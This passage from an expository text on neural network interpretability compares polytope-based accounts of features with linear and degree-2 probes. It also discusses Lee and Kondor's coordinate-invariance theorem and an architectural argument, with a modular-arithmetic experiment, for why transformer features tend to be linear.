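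The number of these small polytopes grows exponentially with the number of units, so Black and colleagues give each a spline code, a list of 1s and 0s that records which units are on. Two neighbouring polytopes usually differ in one unit and have similar maps. Black and colleagues propose that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes, within which a direction may keep one meaning even if it does not across the whole space. When they scaled up the activations that a picture of a cougar produced in one layer, without changing their direction, the network's answer changed to "cheetah".

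They tested three predictions, with mixed results. The first was that small regions would have a single meaning even where directions have several. Most of the clusters they found in an image classifier and in GPT-2 had one meaning, and so did clusters of the spline codes alone. But the directions they extracted by a standard method also had largely one meaning each, as the linear view would predict.

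The second prediction was that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This was true in a trained network but not in an untrained one. The difference was small but grew towards the output.

The third prediction was that scaling an activation up or down would change the predicted class where the boundaries were dense. The boundaries did become denser as the activation shrank towards 0, but the class also changed often when the activation grew very large, where there were few boundaries. Black and colleagues say they are not sure whether the added complexity is worth the gains. Polytopes describe a ReLU network's calculation exactly, but nobody has yet shown how to break that description into features that people can understand one at a time.

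### How flexible a probe may be

Defenders of linear probes can respond to all these cases by arguing that a flexible enough probe will find almost anything. A control task can show that a probe is memorising labels, but a probe can also do a calculation that the network never does. In the earlier example of a layer with one unit for cats and another for outdoor photographs, a nonlinear probe could identify "a cat outdoors or a dog indoors" perfectly, even in new photographs, although the network never combines the two units' outputs.

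Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive a limit on probes from a principle. Imagine two models that give the same scores to every input through linear readouts. If each readout gives different scores to different hidden points, and the hidden points do not all lie in some smaller flat space, then the last hidden layers must be related by

h* = A·h + b

where A is an invertible matrix. The axes of either layer are therefore arbitrary. Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should not depend on them, so if a probe in the family can read a property from h, another probe in the family should give the same scores from h*.

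Linear probes meet this condition, but a family that contains only multiples of the product h1·h2 does not. Substituting h1 = u + v and h2 = u − v turns the product into u² − v², which is not a multiple of u·v. Lee and Kondor prove that if a family meeting the condition is also a finite-dimensional linear space, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree (or contain only the zero function). Linear probes are the case of degree 1. Degree 2 adds squares and products, which is enough for XOR, because x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 gives the correct output for all four inputs.

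In a test of detecting agreement between tokens in the Pythia language models, a simple kind of degree-2 probe scored 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points higher than a linear probe (guessing scores 50). Slightly richer probes can therefore detect some of what linear probes miss.

The theorem excludes other probes largely because it requires the family to be a linear space. Neural probes with ten ReLU units, for example, have a fixed number of parameters and still have ten units after any affine change of coordinates. The theorem excludes them because the sum of two such probes can need twenty units. Lee and Kondor's own degree-2 probes use a limited number of products, so they do not form a linear space either.

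The theorem also gives no rule for choosing the degree. Even a full degree-2 probe on a layer of 4,096 units has 8,394,753 adjustable numbers. By Cover's theorem, it could fit any labelling of that many points if they were in general position in the larger space of squares and products. Controls are therefore still needed. The argument about coordinates also applies only to the last hidden layer, because two models with the same output can have earlier layers that are not affinely related.

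### The argument from transformer architecture

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that researchers need nonlinear probes less often than these cases suggest. Their argument concerns transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Attention passes information from one token to another through a linear map, and another linear map turns the last layer's activations into scores for the next token. They argue that a feature has to take a linear form to pass through these steps.

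They call a feature communicable if it occurs in more than one context and a linear step can recover it. Their theorem states that the information about such a feature lies in the same subspace in every context. This is because, if the weighted sum w·h recovers the feature, only the position of h along w matters, and w is fixed.

This explanation of why features are linear is largely circular, because linear recovery is part of the definition of "communicable". The theorem does not show that every feature a transformer uses is communicable. Transformers also have nonlinear layers between attention steps. Each unit in those layers starts by taking a weighted sum, so it reads a direction, but several units together can compute the XOR of two features. The XOR category would not be linear in the layer before, even though the two features would be.

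Saurez and colleagues found evidence that the form of the readout matters. They trained a small transformer with a nonlinear readout, instead of the usual linear one, to divide numbers modulo 97. It reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The probe did well above the 1% expected from guessing among 97 answers, but it still got most problems wrong. In some runs where the network arranged the numbers in a circle, the linear probe also succeeded.

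The experiment shows that a nonlinear readout allows a network to encode categories in ways that linear probes cannot decode. It also suggests why such codes should be rare just before a linear readout, where correct answers require linear separability. It is still unclear how far back from the output a linear readout favors linear separability. Training matched transformers with linear and nonlinear readouts and comparing linear and degree-2 probes at every layer would help answer this.
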